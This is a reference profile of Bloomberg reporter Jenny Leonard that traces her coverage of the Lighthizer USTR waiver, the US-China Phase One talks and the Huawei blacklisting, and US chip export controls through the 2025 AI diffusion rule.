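# Jenny Leonard: Bloomberg News Reporter on Trade and Technology Controls

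## Career from Inside U.S. Trade to Bloomberg

Jenny Leonard is a journalist at Bloomberg News. She writes from Germany about economic statecraft, which is the use of trade, investment, sanctions and export controls to pursue foreign policy and security aims. She moved there in April 2025 after more than a decade in Washington, according to *Jenny Leonard*, an undated profile on the website of Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank. In Washington she worked first for a specialist trade newsletter, then on Bloomberg's economics team, then at the White House.

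Most of the dates come from Chris Roush, who reports on business journalists' job changes on the website Talking Biz News. *Leonard hired by Bloomberg to cover trade* (Roush, 2018) lists the outlets that had published Leonard's earlier print and video pieces: Vice News, USA Today, the Texas Tribune, the Marine Corps Times and the newspaper group McClatchy. When Bloomberg hired her in April 2018, she had been a reporter in Washington for three years and had covered trade policy for two.

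Published accounts of Leonard's education agree on Northwestern University but conflict on the rest, and none explains the discrepancy. In 2018, Roush reported that she had a bachelor's degree in American studies from Duke University and a master's in journalism from Northwestern. Bruegel lists Northwestern's Medill School of Journalism and Humboldt University in Berlin, but it gives no degree or subject for Humboldt and doesn't mention Duke.

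### Inside U.S. Trade

Leonard was associate editor of Inside U.S. Trade for more than two years before she joined Bloomberg in May 2018. The publication's owner, Inside Washington Publishers, began in 1980 with a weekly on the Environmental Protection Agency and now sells news about federal policy in fields from defence to health care. The company has about 65 employees, 55 of them in editorial jobs, and hires both new journalism graduates and veterans of thirty years. It sells subscriptions, organisation-wide licences and single articles.

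Those customers are mostly professionals. *Inside U.S. Trade Online*, an entry in Cision's media directory, lists the readers as government personnel, lobbyists and trade companies, and the stories would make little sense to anyone who did not work with trade law or policy. On one day in April 2026, the front page of the publication's website, Inside Trade, carried a complaint that the Commerce Department had "unnecessarily" reduced a preliminary duty rate on Russian palladium. Another item was about which of two lawsuits a judge's exchanges with the customs agency over tariff refunds would continue in.

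A reporter at a publication like Inside U.S. Trade learns procedure, because its readers work in trade and will notice mistakes about it. The publication also covers subjects close to those Leonard later covered for a much larger audience. Brett Fortnam, who has worked there since 2014 and so overlapped with her, covers US-China talks on intellectual property and forced technology transfer and the Commerce Department's export control reforms, according to his Inside Trade staff biography, *Brett Fortnam*.

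### The Lighthizer nomination

Roush's 2018 notice credits Leonard with breaking stories about the first Trump administration's trade team and agenda, and specifically mentions her reporting on the legal implications of Robert Lighthizer's nomination as US Trade Representative. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) negotiates trade agreements for the United States, and the Senate must confirm the president's nominee to lead it, whose title is also USTR. Lighthizer was a Washington trade lawyer who had already served as a deputy USTR. His qualifications were not in doubt, but a former client raised a legal problem for his nomination.

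Leonard set out the problem on 23 January 2017, three days after Donald Trump took office, in Inside Trade's *Sources* (2017). Since 1995 the Trade Act of 1974 has barred from the job anyone who has "directly" represented, helped or advised a foreign government or political party in trade talks or a trade dispute "with the United States". Lobbyists for foreign governments must register with the Justice Department, and their filings included a contract that Lighthizer signed in November 1985 with Brazil's Sugar and Alcohol Institute, then part of a Brazilian ministry. American producers were seeking duties on Brazilian ethanol, and under the contract Lighthizer's law firm would help persuade the administration, Congress and the producers to settle.

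Leonard also found the precedent in Charlene Barshefsky, whom Bill Clinton nominated as USTR in December 1996. Barshefsky had done legal work on Canadian trade matters, and Congress passed a joint resolution in March 1997 to exempt her. Leonard left open whether a resolution would be enough for Lighthizer or Congress would have to amend the law.

The Wall Street Journal also covered the conflict. Kelley Drye's *The Wall Street Journal Quotes Partner Paul Rosenthal on Trump Pick* (2017), a law firm's notice dated 24 January, concerns the Journal's article, but the dates do not show who published first. Rosenthal, a trade lawyer, saw no problem, since the Brazilian case had set one industry against another and the two governments were not negotiating. But Leonard's *Hatch concedes Lighthizer confirmation requires waiver; some Finance members undecided on vote* (2017), published two weeks after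 her first article, quoted Senator Orrin Hatch, who chaired the committee handling the nomination, as saying that Lighthizer "has to have a waiver" and would get one.

The Justice Department gave the government's legal answer on 13 March in *Appointment of United States Trade Representative* (2017), an opinion written for the White House counsel. The department had held since 1996 that the bar was unconstitutional because Congress may not narrow the president's choice of appointees in this way. Clinton had nevertheless said he would follow it in practice. The lawyers therefore considered what the result would be if the bar were valid, and their answer depended on the word "with".

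In the kind of case Lighthizer worked on, an American industry complains that foreign goods are being sold at less than fair value or with a subsidy. The Commerce Department decides whether the dumping or subsidy exists, and the US International Trade Commission decides whether it has injured the American industry. Extra duties follow only if both answers are yes. According to the opinion, the government acts as a judge between two parties until then, so neither party has a dispute "with" it. That changes if someone challenges the result in the Court of International Trade, where the United States becomes the defendant. Lighthizer's work for Brazil ended in February 1986, before the court challenge on 20 May. By that reasoning, the work did not involve a dispute with the United States. Neither did a second engagement, for a Chinese chamber of commerce in a 1991 case about electric fans, which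 Leonard's January article had not mentioned.

Barshefsky's case had a different outcome. In 1996 the department had concluded that advising a foreign government on ending a trade agreement with the United States concerned a dispute with the United States, even if no dispute ever broke out.

The opinion's weak point is that Lighthizer's firm had described its task in 1985 as settling "disputes between Brazil and the United States", which sounds much like what the statute forbids. The Justice Department lawyers relied on the White House's assurance that the "disputes" were simply the pending investigations. This made it unnecessary to decide whether Lighthizer had "directly" represented Brazil, so they left that question open.

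Congress waived the bar anyway. Dupont (2017), in *Finance Committee unanimously votes to approve Lighthizer confirmation, waiver*, described weeks of argument in which Democrats tried to tie their support to a bill on miners' health care and pensions. The committee approved the nominee 26 to 0, according to FreightWaves' *The trade policy pecking order*. Congress then passed the waiver as part of a spending law, worded to cover the next USTR if that person had been a deputy before 1995, and the Senate confirmed Lighthizer on 11 May 2017. Leonard had written in January that he could be disqualified unless Congress acted. The Justice Department disagreed with that reading of the law, but she was right that the Senate would insist on a waiver.

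### Reporting from unnamed officials

The January article is based on "documents obtained by Inside U.S. Trade and sources familiar with the issue", and phrases like "sources familiar with the issue" are common in trade and White House reporting. The reporter normally knows who the source is, and the two agree on terms before they talk. "On background" usually means that the reporter may use the information but describe the source only loosely, for example as an official or a person close to the talks. "Off the record" usually means that the reporter may not publish the information. Usage varies, so careful reporters first agree with the source on what the terms mean.

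Officials ask for such terms because they could lose their jobs for talking, because they are fighting a colleague, or because they want to see how people react to a proposal before anyone has to take responsibility for it. Readers cannot tell which reason applies, but they can look at what other evidence supports each claim. That evidence may vary a lot within a single article.

In Leonard's Lighthizer article, anyone could check the contract and the statute, but a more interesting anecdote near the end is hearsay. Bob Dole, the Republican Senate leader, had put the bar into the 1995 law, and Lighthizer, who later became treasurer of Dole's presidential campaign, had supposedly lobbied for it. If so, he had helped create the obstacle he now faced. Leonard attributes the lobbying claim to unnamed people and reports only what Lighthizer "was said to have" done, which makes clear that her sources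 were repeating what they had heard.

Some reports based on anonymous sources can be checked later. On 26 May 2017, Leonard cited unnamed sources in reporting that Gregg Doud, the head of a commodities trade group, would be USTR's chief agricultural negotiator. The sources said that vetting was still under way and that they did not know when the choice would be announced. Inside Trade's *Transition 2016-2017* records that the White House later confirmed the choice, and credits Leonard. Reports about plans are harder to judge than reports about appointments that are later confirmed. If the president drops a plan that officials have described, a report that was accurate when published may look wrong a month later.

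The same page also credits her with reporting that didn't rely on a secret source. In May 2017, English-language media widely repeated that Trump had called Germans "very bad". Leonard went back to the German reports and found that they pointed to Germany's trade surplus with the United States. Trump's economic adviser Gary Cohn then said the president's problem was with German trade.

### Trade reporter at Bloomberg

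Bloomberg hired Leonard in April 2018 to cover trade, and she started on the economics team in May. Stephanie Flanders, who ran Bloomberg's economics coverage, told the newsroom in an April 2019 staff announcement that "we are all trade reporters now" (reprinted in Roush, 2019, *Bloomberg’s Murray moving to London to oversee global trade coverage*). Leonard reported on the talks that led to the Phase One deal, the partial US-China trade agreement signed in January 2020. Her pandemic coverage included an April 2020 story, republished on Fortune's *Jenny Leonard* page, about a plan to let struggling firms defer import tariffs, except those on Chinese goods.

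All her coverage since then has involved tariffs and export controls, which are easy to confuse. A tariff is a tax on imports. The importer pays it to the government, and the goods still arrive, usually at a higher price. An export control restricts goods or technology leaving the country. The seller needs a government licence or may not sell at all. The purpose is to keep a product from reaching certain users, and the control raises almost no revenue.

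Different officials run them. USTR negotiates, and it investigated the Chinese practices that became the legal ground for Trump's first-term tariffs on China. The Commerce Department handles the dumping and subsidy cases described above, and its Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces most export controls on commercial technology. One of the bureau's main instruments is the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that can receive US goods and technology only under a licence. A company can be listed without having broken any law if US officials see a risk to national security or foreign policy. The best-known case is the Chinese telecoms equipment maker Huawei, which has been on the list since 2019.

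A trade negotiation can cover both trade rules and technology controls, even though the former are nominally about commerce and the latter about security. A reporter who covers only USTR will then miss the security side. The people overlap as well. Jamieson Greer, who became U.S. Trade Representative in February 2025, had been Lighthizer's chief of staff and worked on both the China tariffs and the Phase One deal, according to USTR's *Biographies Key Officials*.

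### The White House, then Germany

In January 2021, days before Joe Biden's inauguration, Leonard moved from the economics team to the White House team, as *Bloomberg’s Leonard moving to White House team* (Roush, 2021) announced. She stayed for four years and into the start of Trump's second term, focusing particularly on international economics and national security.

The 15 stories that Fortune republished between January 2023 and June 2025 give some idea of what Leonard covers, though they are one magazine's selection and far from her full output. Some are general White House news, such as Kamala Harris's shortlist of running mates or Trump's plans for the chair of the Federal Reserve. But nine of the 15 headlines mention China or something Chinese, and several others concern tariffs or the chips used to train and run AI models. She shares the byline on 14 of the stories with at least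 one named colleague, and because the bylines don't show who found what, credit for those stories belongs to the group.

Bruegel dates her move to Germany to April 2025. Roush (2025) reported on 16 June, in *Bloomberg’s Leonard moves to Germany*, that she was covering economic policy there. Leonard had written on LinkedIn that the beat included "many of the topics I’ve been following for years", among them trade and national security, along with new projects. She still had bylines on Washington stories after the move, one in May about US plans to let the United Arab Emirates buy Nvidia chips and another in early June about Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China.

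By the autumn the German work made up most of her reporting. Her author page at Bloomberg Government, a Bloomberg service on public policy, lists six stories from 23 October to 2 December 2025. Four are about rare earths, metals for which Europe depends heavily on China. Bruegel's profile lists her for an event on the EU's economic security framework on 1 December. Those are the latest firm dates for her in the post, and no announcement of another move had surfaced by December 2026. Roush (2026), in *Bloomberg's Diaz to cover the trade beat*, reported in June that Alicia Diaz, previously a congressional reporter, was now covering Leonard's original beat, trade and USTR, for Bloomberg from Washington.

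## Reporting on the US-China trade talks and Huawei, 2018 to 2020

In May 2018, the month Leonard started at Bloomberg, Chinese Vice Premier Liu He told reporters after talks in Washington that the two countries had pledged not to fight a trade war. The first US tariffs on Chinese goods took effect in July. China retaliated, Trump extended the tariffs to about $250 billion of imports, and in December he and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce. Trump would delay raising the rate on $200 billion of those goods from 10% to 25% while negotiators looked for a deal.

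Leonard covered the negotiations until the US and China signed a trade deal in January 2020. Her stories gave three likely dates for the signing, and each passed without one.

### Close to a deal, March to May 2019

Leonard published two stories on 4 March 2019 that described a trade deal as near. *U.S., China Said Near Deal That Could End Most U.S. Tariffs* (Leonard, 2019) cited two people familiar with the talks and reported that the deal could lift "most or all" US tariffs if China kept its promises. It credited the Wall Street Journal with an earlier, similar report. An explainer, *U.S., China Are Close to a Trade Deal* (Leonard, 2019), added that the two presidents could sign "as early as this month".

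The explainer described the contents more carefully and has held up better. Some of Trump's advisers wanted to keep tariffs until China had met all its pledges, which could take months or years. Lighthizer, who led the talks for the US, planned regular consultations, with unilateral US action if they failed. The US was asking China to give up its right to retaliate. Leonard pointed out that the consultations looked like the old dialogues with China, which the administration had promised to abandon because they hadn't worked. China had also offered to buy an extra $1.2 trillion of American goods over six years. Lighthizer wanted more than this "soybean solution". Above all, he wanted China to change how it treated foreign companies' intellectual property and technology.

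March passed without a signing. On 17 April, Leonard and Curran (2019) reported in *How the U.S.-China Trade War Has Reached a Turning Point* that a signing was possible in late May, citing one unnamed person. The same person said that Lighthizer and Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin would go to Beijing in the week of 29 April, and that Liu might come to Washington the week after. Both trips took place on schedule. The signing date was less certain than the travel plans because nobody could know in April whether Trump and Xi would accept the terms.

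On 5 May Trump threatened on Twitter to raise the tariffs after all, because the talks were moving too slowly. Two days later, *China's Top Negotiator Heads to Washington Following Trump's Trade War Threat* (Donnan, Leonard and Hamlin, 2019) reported that Liu would still come to Washington. Much of the story, which Fortune (2019) republished, comes from officials speaking on the record. Mnuchin said that negotiators had settled about 90% of the agreement when China sent a new draft that withdrew language on several issues. Lighthizer called this "an erosion of commitments". The story includes no Chinese reply to that charge.

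Despite Liu's visit, the US raised the rate to 25% on 10 May, and China responded with higher tariffs on about $60 billion of American goods from 1 June, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Leonard, Steven Yang and Shawn Donnan had reported that the Chinese tariffs would take effect one minute after the American ones, according to a summary in Bloomberg Government's *What to Know in Washington*. China may have changed its plan, or the reporters' sources may have been wrong.

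Donnan, who also covered trade from Washington, shares the byline on four of the 15 Leonard stories that Fortune lists from March 2019 to June 2020, more than any other co-author. They are the stories on Liu's trip, the December agreement and the signing, and one on Trump's delay of car tariffs on the EU and Japan. Leonard's only solo bylines on the list are two explainers, from March and December 2019.

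### The Huawei listing

On 15 May 2019, five days after the tariff increase, the Commerce Department announced it was adding Huawei and 70 affiliates to the Entity List. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross presented the step as a way to stop foreign-owned entities from misusing American technology, according to the Oman Observer's *US blacklists Huawei as trade dispute clouds global outlook* (2019).

Leonard, Wadhams and Talev (2019), in *Trump Blacklisted Huawei After China Trade War Negotiations Stalled*, reported that officials had discussed action against Huawei for months, including possible economic sanctions, but had held back for fear of disrupting the trade talks. Once the talks broke down, officials acted so quickly that they had to scramble to put the measures in place. The story attributes this account to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

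Some officials also waited because they worried that Trump would drop the restrictions on Huawei as a favour to Xi or in return for soybean purchases. In 2018 the Commerce Department had banned another Chinese telecoms company, ZTE, from buying American technology. ZTE almost collapsed within three months, and Trump then lifted the ban at Xi's request.

If the sources were right, the trade talks explain why the government acted in May and not earlier. Leonard and her co-authors left open whether it acted to get a better trade deal. The administration consistently denied any link between the talks and its actions against Chinese telecoms companies. In Talev, Shields and Donnan (2019), another Bloomberg story from that month, an official said that a separate order on telecoms technology had nothing to do with the trade conflict. But in December 2018 Trump himself had told Reuters that he would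 intervene in the US attempt to extradite Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive, if it helped him get a trade deal. The South China Morning Post's *Inside Donald Trump’s blacklisting of Huawei* also connected the timing to the negotiations, and described the decision as a victory for hardliners over a rival camp in the White House.

### How the licences worked

After the listing, Intel, Qualcomm and Broadcom told employees to stop supplying Huawei until further notice. Leonard's sources said Huawei had expected such a move since at least mid-2018 and had stockpiled enough components to last three months or more.

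The Commerce Department eased the licence requirement within a week. On 20 May it issued a temporary general license, which companies could use without applying individually. The license lasted 90 days and covered a narrow set of work to keep existing networks and equipment running and support existing mobile services, according to Winston & Strawn's *BIS Further Extends Huawei Temporary General License* (2019). In the US, it mainly helped small phone carriers that already used Huawei equipment and needed spare parts and software patches. The department extended it in August and again in November, to 16 February 2020. By then it covered Huawei and 114 affiliates outside the US, and companies that relied on it had to keep certifications and other records, according to Thompson Hine's summary of the department's notice (2019).

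A supplier that wanted to sell Huawei anything else had to apply for a specific licence, and applications accumulated for six months. On 19 November Ross told Fox Business that the department had received "290-something requests" and had started sending approvals and "20-day intent-to-deny letters". Leonard and King (2019) reported this the next day in *Some Huawei U.S. Suppliers Get Commerce Okay to Resume Business, Others Denied*. An intent-to-deny letter gives a company 20 days to respond before a planned refusal becomes final, so the word "Denied" in the headline was premature.

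VOA reported that the department had confirmed it had begun issuing licences. An industry official told Nakashima, Marks and Whalen (2019) that the department had approved about a quarter of the applications (*U.S. approves first licenses for tech sales to Huawei*). A US official gave Reuters almost the same share, according to Ding (2019) (*U.S. Allows Some Firms to Restart Sales to Huawei, Including Microsoft*). That is roughly 70 approvals, and many of the other 220 or so applications may still have been pending rather than refused.

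Leonard's two November stories identify only one supplier as a licence holder, Microsoft, and name no company that the department turned down. In *Microsoft Among Companies Granted U.S. License to Sell Software to Huawei*, Leonard and Bass (2019) quoted Microsoft's statement that the department had approved its request to export "mass-market software" on 20 November. IndustryWeek added that Microsoft sold Windows and Office to Huawei and would not explain what "mass-market" covered.

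Leonard and Bass also reported that a bipartisan group of senators had asked Trump to suspend the approvals because Huawei remained a threat to American telecoms networks. The senators wanted a report on the criteria for deciding whether a licence would pose a threat. Technology companies had argued for months that the listing hurt their business, and many had struggled to find out what they could still sell.

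### The report on investment limits

On 27 September 2019 Bloomberg reported that the administration was discussing limits on American investment in China. Nathan Sheets, a former Treasury undersecretary, told Bloomberg that some of the options would disrupt markets on the scale of "a kind of Huawei announcement". The text of the report in InvestmentNews, *White House weighs limits on U.S. portfolio flows into China* (2019), has no byline. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *U.S. proposal spurs China-stock fall*, which combined the report with market news, credits five Bloomberg reporters, including Leonard, Donnan and Saleha Mohsin. Those three also wrote Bloomberg's follow-up on 30 September.

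The unnamed sources described three options. The government could force Chinese companies off US stock exchanges, limit what government pension funds put into China, or limit the Chinese companies in stock indexes that US firms manage. According to the report, action was not imminent and nobody had worked out how to carry out any of the options. Trump had allowed the discussion but would have to approve any plan. The sources said that White House trade adviser Peter Navarro was leading the push and that the National Economic Council chaired the meetings. Navarro, the White House and the Treasury declined to comment. Shares in the Chinese retailer Alibaba fell 5% that day.

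Treasury spokeswoman Monica Crowley responded over the weekend that the administration was "not contemplating blocking Chinese companies from listing shares" in the US "at this time", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Officials Play Down Reports of China Investment Limits*. She did not address pension funds or indexes. Navarro went further on CNBC on Monday and called the story "fake news". He acknowledged that the White House was looking at issues with Chinese stocks, but would not say what Bloomberg had got wrong.

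On its face, the Treasury's statement about delisting contradicts the report. Both could be accurate if staff were discussing an idea that their superiors had not taken up. Navarro's denial is harder to assess because he identified no error. But he also said he would not discuss what was "going on behind closed doors", and correcting a detail might have meant doing that.

Other newsrooms' reporting supported Bloomberg's, though they may all have talked to the same few officials. Reuters had its own sources for the delisting idea, according to Wilson (2019) in *Shares steady as investors shrug off U.S. delisting threat*, and the Financial Times and the New York Times ran similar stories. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2019), which advises Congress, was more guarded, summarising the episode under the heading "rumored" White House action. On 8 October Bloomberg reported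 that the discussions had moved forward and now focused on government pension funds, according to Reuters' *White House eyes ways to limit capital flows to China* (2019).

The pension idea became policy first, in May 2020, when the board of the federal employees' retirement fund, under pressure from the administration, put off a plan to invest in an index that included Chinese shares. That November Trump barred Americans from investing in companies that the Pentagon had linked to China's military. In December he signed a law under which Chinese companies can lose their US listings if American inspectors cannot check their audits. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg had described real plans, but the Treasury's qualifier "at this time" was also fair, because the delisting law came more than a year later.

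### The Phase One deal

Trump announced a first-phase agreement with China on 11 October 2019 and said it could be on paper within weeks, though it took nine. On 12 December, Leonard, Donnan, Mohsin and Jennifer Jacobs reported in *U.S. and China Agree to a 'Phase One' Trade Deal* (2019) that Trump had approved the terms, averting tariffs on another $160 billion of goods that were due three days later. Their sources said the legal text was not final, and the reporters noted that Trump had rejected deals with China before. The deal held this time, and China's vice commerce minister confirmed the next day that the two sides had agreed on a text, according to Fortune's *Trump Reaches Trade Deal with China* (2019). Lighthizer brought a print-out of all 86 pages to a press briefing.

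Those pages were not yet public. In *What's in the U.S.-China Phase One Trade Deal*, published on 16 December, Leonard (2019) pieced together the contents from the briefing and a USTR fact sheet. The US would halve its 15% tariff on about $120 billion of goods and keep the 25% tariff on $250 billion. If trade stayed at those levels, the yearly tariff bill would fall from about $80 billion to about $71 billion, a much smaller cut than the "most or all" in the March report. China promised no specific tariff cuts.

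China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years, half as much per year as the offer Leonard had reported in March. It also agreed to stop forcing foreign companies to hand over technology in return for market access. If one side accused the other of breaking the agreement, the dispute would go to a joint working group, then to ministers if the group couldn't settle it, and could end in new tariffs. The deal left out subsidies to Chinese state-owned firms, digital trade and cyber intrusions, which the US wanted to discuss in a second phase.

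Leonard expected a signing in the first week of January, probably by Lighthizer and Liu. On 31 December, Trump tweeted that he would sign on 15 January (MPR News, 2019). He did so at the White House (The American Presidency Project, *Remarks With Vice Premier Liu He of China*, 2020). Xi did not attend, although Trump had wanted to sign alongside him (Phelps, *President Trump signs partial trade deal with China*, 2020).

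That morning, Donnan, Leonard and Sink (2020) described in *Trump prepares to sign ‘beautiful monster’ Phase One trade deal with China* how unusual the agreement was. Trade pacts normally set rules and leave the buying to markets, but this one had a classified annex listing what China would buy. People briefed on the annex said it included an extra $32 billion of farm goods and $50 billion of gas and crude oil. Stephen Vaughn, Lighthizer's former general counsel, called the deal "a major victory for the president" and said China's commitments were stronger than in earlier agreements. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at a Washington think tank, was "prepared to be disappointed" and doubted that the terms would justify such a long conflict. China went on to buy far less than it had promised.

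In May 2019 Huawei's executives expected a trade deal to let them buy from American suppliers again. But the deal left the company on the Entity List. Donnan and his co-authors named Huawei as the most likely next flash point because the administration was considering further limits on its supplies. The Commerce Department imposed new limits in May 2020, when it extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment.

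## Reporting on chip export controls, 2021 to 2025

Leonard joined the White House team in January 2021, during a global chip shortage that was stopping car production. The Biden administration suspected that some buyers were hoarding chips. In September, Leonard reported in *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data* (2021) that the administration might use the Defense Production Act to force companies to disclose their chip inventories and sales. The act is a Cold War law that lets the president direct industrial production in a crisis.

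Nearly all of the story comes from an on-the-record interview with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The Commerce Department had just sent companies a voluntary questionnaire with a 45-day deadline, and Raimondo said that if they didn't comply, "they'll leave me no choice". Suppliers had complained that customers were stockpiling, so nobody could tell how high real demand was. Customers had complained that suppliers promised one quantity and then offered half. Raimondo had an obvious reason to make the threat in public, since companies that read it were more likely to answer. The law firm ArentFox Schiff cited the interview in its notice about the questionnaire, *Biden Puts Semiconductor Supply Chains Under Microscope*.

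Chipmakers resisted at first, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC said many companies were struggling with the questions, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). But more than 150 companies had replied by the time the Commerce Department published its findings in January 2022, and the department did not use the law.

### Tougher rules for SMIC

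By December 2021 the administration was also debating how much chipmaking equipment China should be able to buy. Leonard and King (2021), in *Shares of China's largest chipmaker sink to lowest close*, reported that the National Security Council would meet the next day to discuss Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp. (SMIC). Existing rules blocked exports to SMIC of machinery "uniquely required" for advanced chips, which left out the many machines that can make both advanced and older chips. One proposal would change the wording to "capable for use" to cover those machines, which would hurt American suppliers such as Applied Materials.

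The unnamed sources also described a dispute between agencies. The Defense Department and the National Security Council wanted the US to act alone. The Commerce Department wanted other equipment-making countries to join in, because otherwise companies such as Tokyo Electron in Japan would take the sales that US companies lost. Raimondo had made a similar point on the record a week earlier, telling Bloomberg that controls were "not effective" if China could buy the same equipment from an ally. The Commerce Department and the council declined to comment on the deliberations. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman accused US politicians of stretching the concept of national security. SMIC's shares fell 6.4% in Hong Kong.

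Biden had approved a much broader set of controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). The Commerce Department issued them in October 2022, before any ally had agreed to match them. The controls restricted sales of chipmaking equipment and AI chips to China.

Governments restrict exports of AI chips because the same computing power can run a chatbot or support weapons and intelligence work. Training a large model takes thousands of these chips, and few companies can design or make them, so they are easier to control than software, which anyone can copy. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the US aim as keeping its lead in advanced chips and AI while slowing China down. Chip companies object that they need Chinese revenue to pay for research, and some expect China to respond by building its own industry.

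### Allies and chip executives in 2023

The US acted before the Netherlands and Japan, risking that Dutch and Japanese companies would replace American ones in China. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (27 January 2023) reported that both governments had agreed to restrict equipment sales. Google News lists the story under Leonard and Cagan Koc, but the text on the Canadian site BNN Bloomberg credits only Bloomberg News, with assistance from Ian King.

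According to people familiar with the talks, the Netherlands would stop the equipment maker ASML from selling China at least some immersion lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Japan would set similar limits on Nikon. The governments did not plan to announce the agreement. Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte said that day only that the subject was sensitive and that his government would communicate "in a very limited way". Other newspapers also reported the agreement, and *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, later treated it as fact. Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch rules in September.

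American chip companies tried to stop their own government from further restricting sales to China. Leonard and King (2023), in *Chipmaker CEOs head to Washington to fight restrictions on selling to China*, reported on 15 July that the heads of Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia would lobby officials the following week. Qualcomm got more than 60% of its revenue from the China region, Intel about a quarter and Nvidia about a fifth. The companies declined to comment. Unnamed people said the executives didn't expect to prevent every new measure but hoped to persuade officials that new curbs would damage the White House's attempts to improve relations with Beijing. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House committee on competition with China, said he was "alarmed" by the lobbying and wanted tighter controls.

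The executives met with officials and asked for a pause and a study of how the existing controls were working. Officials listened but promised nothing, according to Bloomberg's *Chip CEOs Urge US to Study Impact of China Curbs* (2023). Leonard and King had expected new rules within weeks, but the Commerce Department published them three months later, on 17 October. There is no public evidence on whether the lobbying caused the delay. The lobbying did not protect the sales that mattered most to Nvidia. The company had adapted two of its AI chips for Chinese customers after the 2022 controls, and the new rules stopped it from selling them, as Hetzner (2023) reported in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*.

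### China's threat to Japan

The Dutch and Japanese rules were weaker than the American ones. ASML and Tokyo Electron could still repair restricted machines already in China, while American companies could not. Washington wanted the allies to end the repairs and to match further controls it was preparing. On 2 September, Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki (2024) reported in *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation.

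The story's most specific detail was that Toyota had privately told the Japanese government that China might cut off minerals needed to build cars. The sources were describing Toyota's fear and did not say that any Chinese official had mentioned minerals. The fear had a precedent in 2010, when China suspended rare earth exports to Japan after a clash in disputed waters. American officials took it seriously enough to work with Japan on a plan to secure mineral supplies.

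The US was also threatening Japan with the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims control over goods made anywhere in the world if they use even a small amount of American technology. A senior administration official, also unnamed, preferred a diplomatic solution but would not rule out using the rule. Saying so to a reporter also put pressure on Tokyo.

Toyota told Bloomberg that it always considers the best way to buy supplies, but neither confirmed nor denied the report. Tokyo Electron and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security declined to comment. China's Foreign Ministry said it opposed efforts to politicise trade and draw other countries into a technology blockade. In Congress, two California Democrats had complained that controls without allied support were hurting American companies. They offered to back tariffs on competing equipment from allied countries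 if necessary.

Biden's officials were confident they would reach an agreement with Japan by the end of 2024, but in December the US instead issued its own new controls and exempted Japanese and Dutch equipment from the extended product rule. In April 2025 Japan's Economy Ministry announced that it would add more than ten items, including some chip-testing equipment, to its control list from 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *China Vows to Respond to Japan’s Chips Export Controls* (2025). China's Commerce Ministry promised "necessary measures" in response. The next day China began requiring export licences for several rare earths. It applied the rule to every country and was responding to new US tariffs, so this wasn't clearly the retaliation Toyota had feared.

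### The AI diffusion rule

The controls had so far covered China, Russia and countries through which chips might reach them. In January 2025, less than two weeks before Biden left office, Hawkins and Leonard (2025), in *Biden to further limit Nvidia AI chip exports in final push*, reported a plan to extend them to most of the world. The rule would divide countries into three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** the US and 18 allies, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, with almost unlimited access.
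- **Tier 2:** most other countries, each with a cap of about 50,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the main type of AI chip) from 2025 to 2027.
- **Tier 3:** China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, about two dozen in all, with a broad ban on shipments to data centres.

Companies could avoid the Tier 2 caps by accepting American security and human rights standards. A company from a Tier 1 country could apply for a single permission to ship chips to data centres in most of the world. It would have to keep at least three quarters of its computing power in Tier 1 countries and put no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. An American company would also have to keep at least half of it in the US. With a million GPUs, for example, an American company would need at least 500,000 in the US and could place at most 70,000 in India.

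The draft also covered model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that are needed to run a copy of it. It barred companies from hosting the weights of powerful closed models in Tier 3 countries, but exempted models whose weights anyone could download.

Hawkins and Leonard relied on people familiar with private discussions, but the percentages suggest that the sources knew the draft text well. The National Security Council declined to comment. Nvidia argued that the rule would "threaten economic growth and U.S. leadership" without reducing misuse, and the Semiconductor Industry Association objected to such a large change during a presidential transition. The case for the rule depended on how badly other countries wanted American chips. The leaders of the House China committee had argued that this demand was a chance to pull countries "out of Beijing's orbit". Buyers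 would accept the conditions if Chinese chips were much worse, as Hawkins and Leonard reported they were, but the conditions could drive buyers to China if its chips improved.

The administration published the rule on Monday 13 January, AFP reported in Fortune's *Biden administration announces more AI chip export restrictions* (2025). Hawkins and Leonard had said it could come as early as the previous Friday. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the same three tiers, 18 allies and chip caps that Bloomberg had reported. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia also criticised the published version, although it usually left such arguments to trade associations.

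### Trump's plans for tougher controls

Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May, which gave the next administration time to change it. On 24 February, Hawkins, Koc and Leonard (2025) reported in *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China* that Trump's officials were considering stricter versions of several controls. They had met Dutch and Japanese officials about stopping ASML and Tokyo Electron engineers from maintaining equipment in China. Some wanted to restrict the chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Others wanted to close a gap in the SMIC rules. Biden had blocked shipments to some of SMIC's plants but allowed case-by-case approval for others, and equipment might move between them.

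Some of the sources were former Biden officials, who explained why their administration had not imposed certain restrictions. They said the Dutch had informally agreed to limit maintenance but backed away after Trump won the election, and that Japan's opposition had stopped them from cutting off the memory chipmaker CXMT. Several people also said Raimondo had declined to restrict Nvidia's China chips when National Security Council staff members asked her to. The story doesn't include Raimondo's side. The White House did not respond immediately, and the Dutch and Japanese ministries declined to comment.

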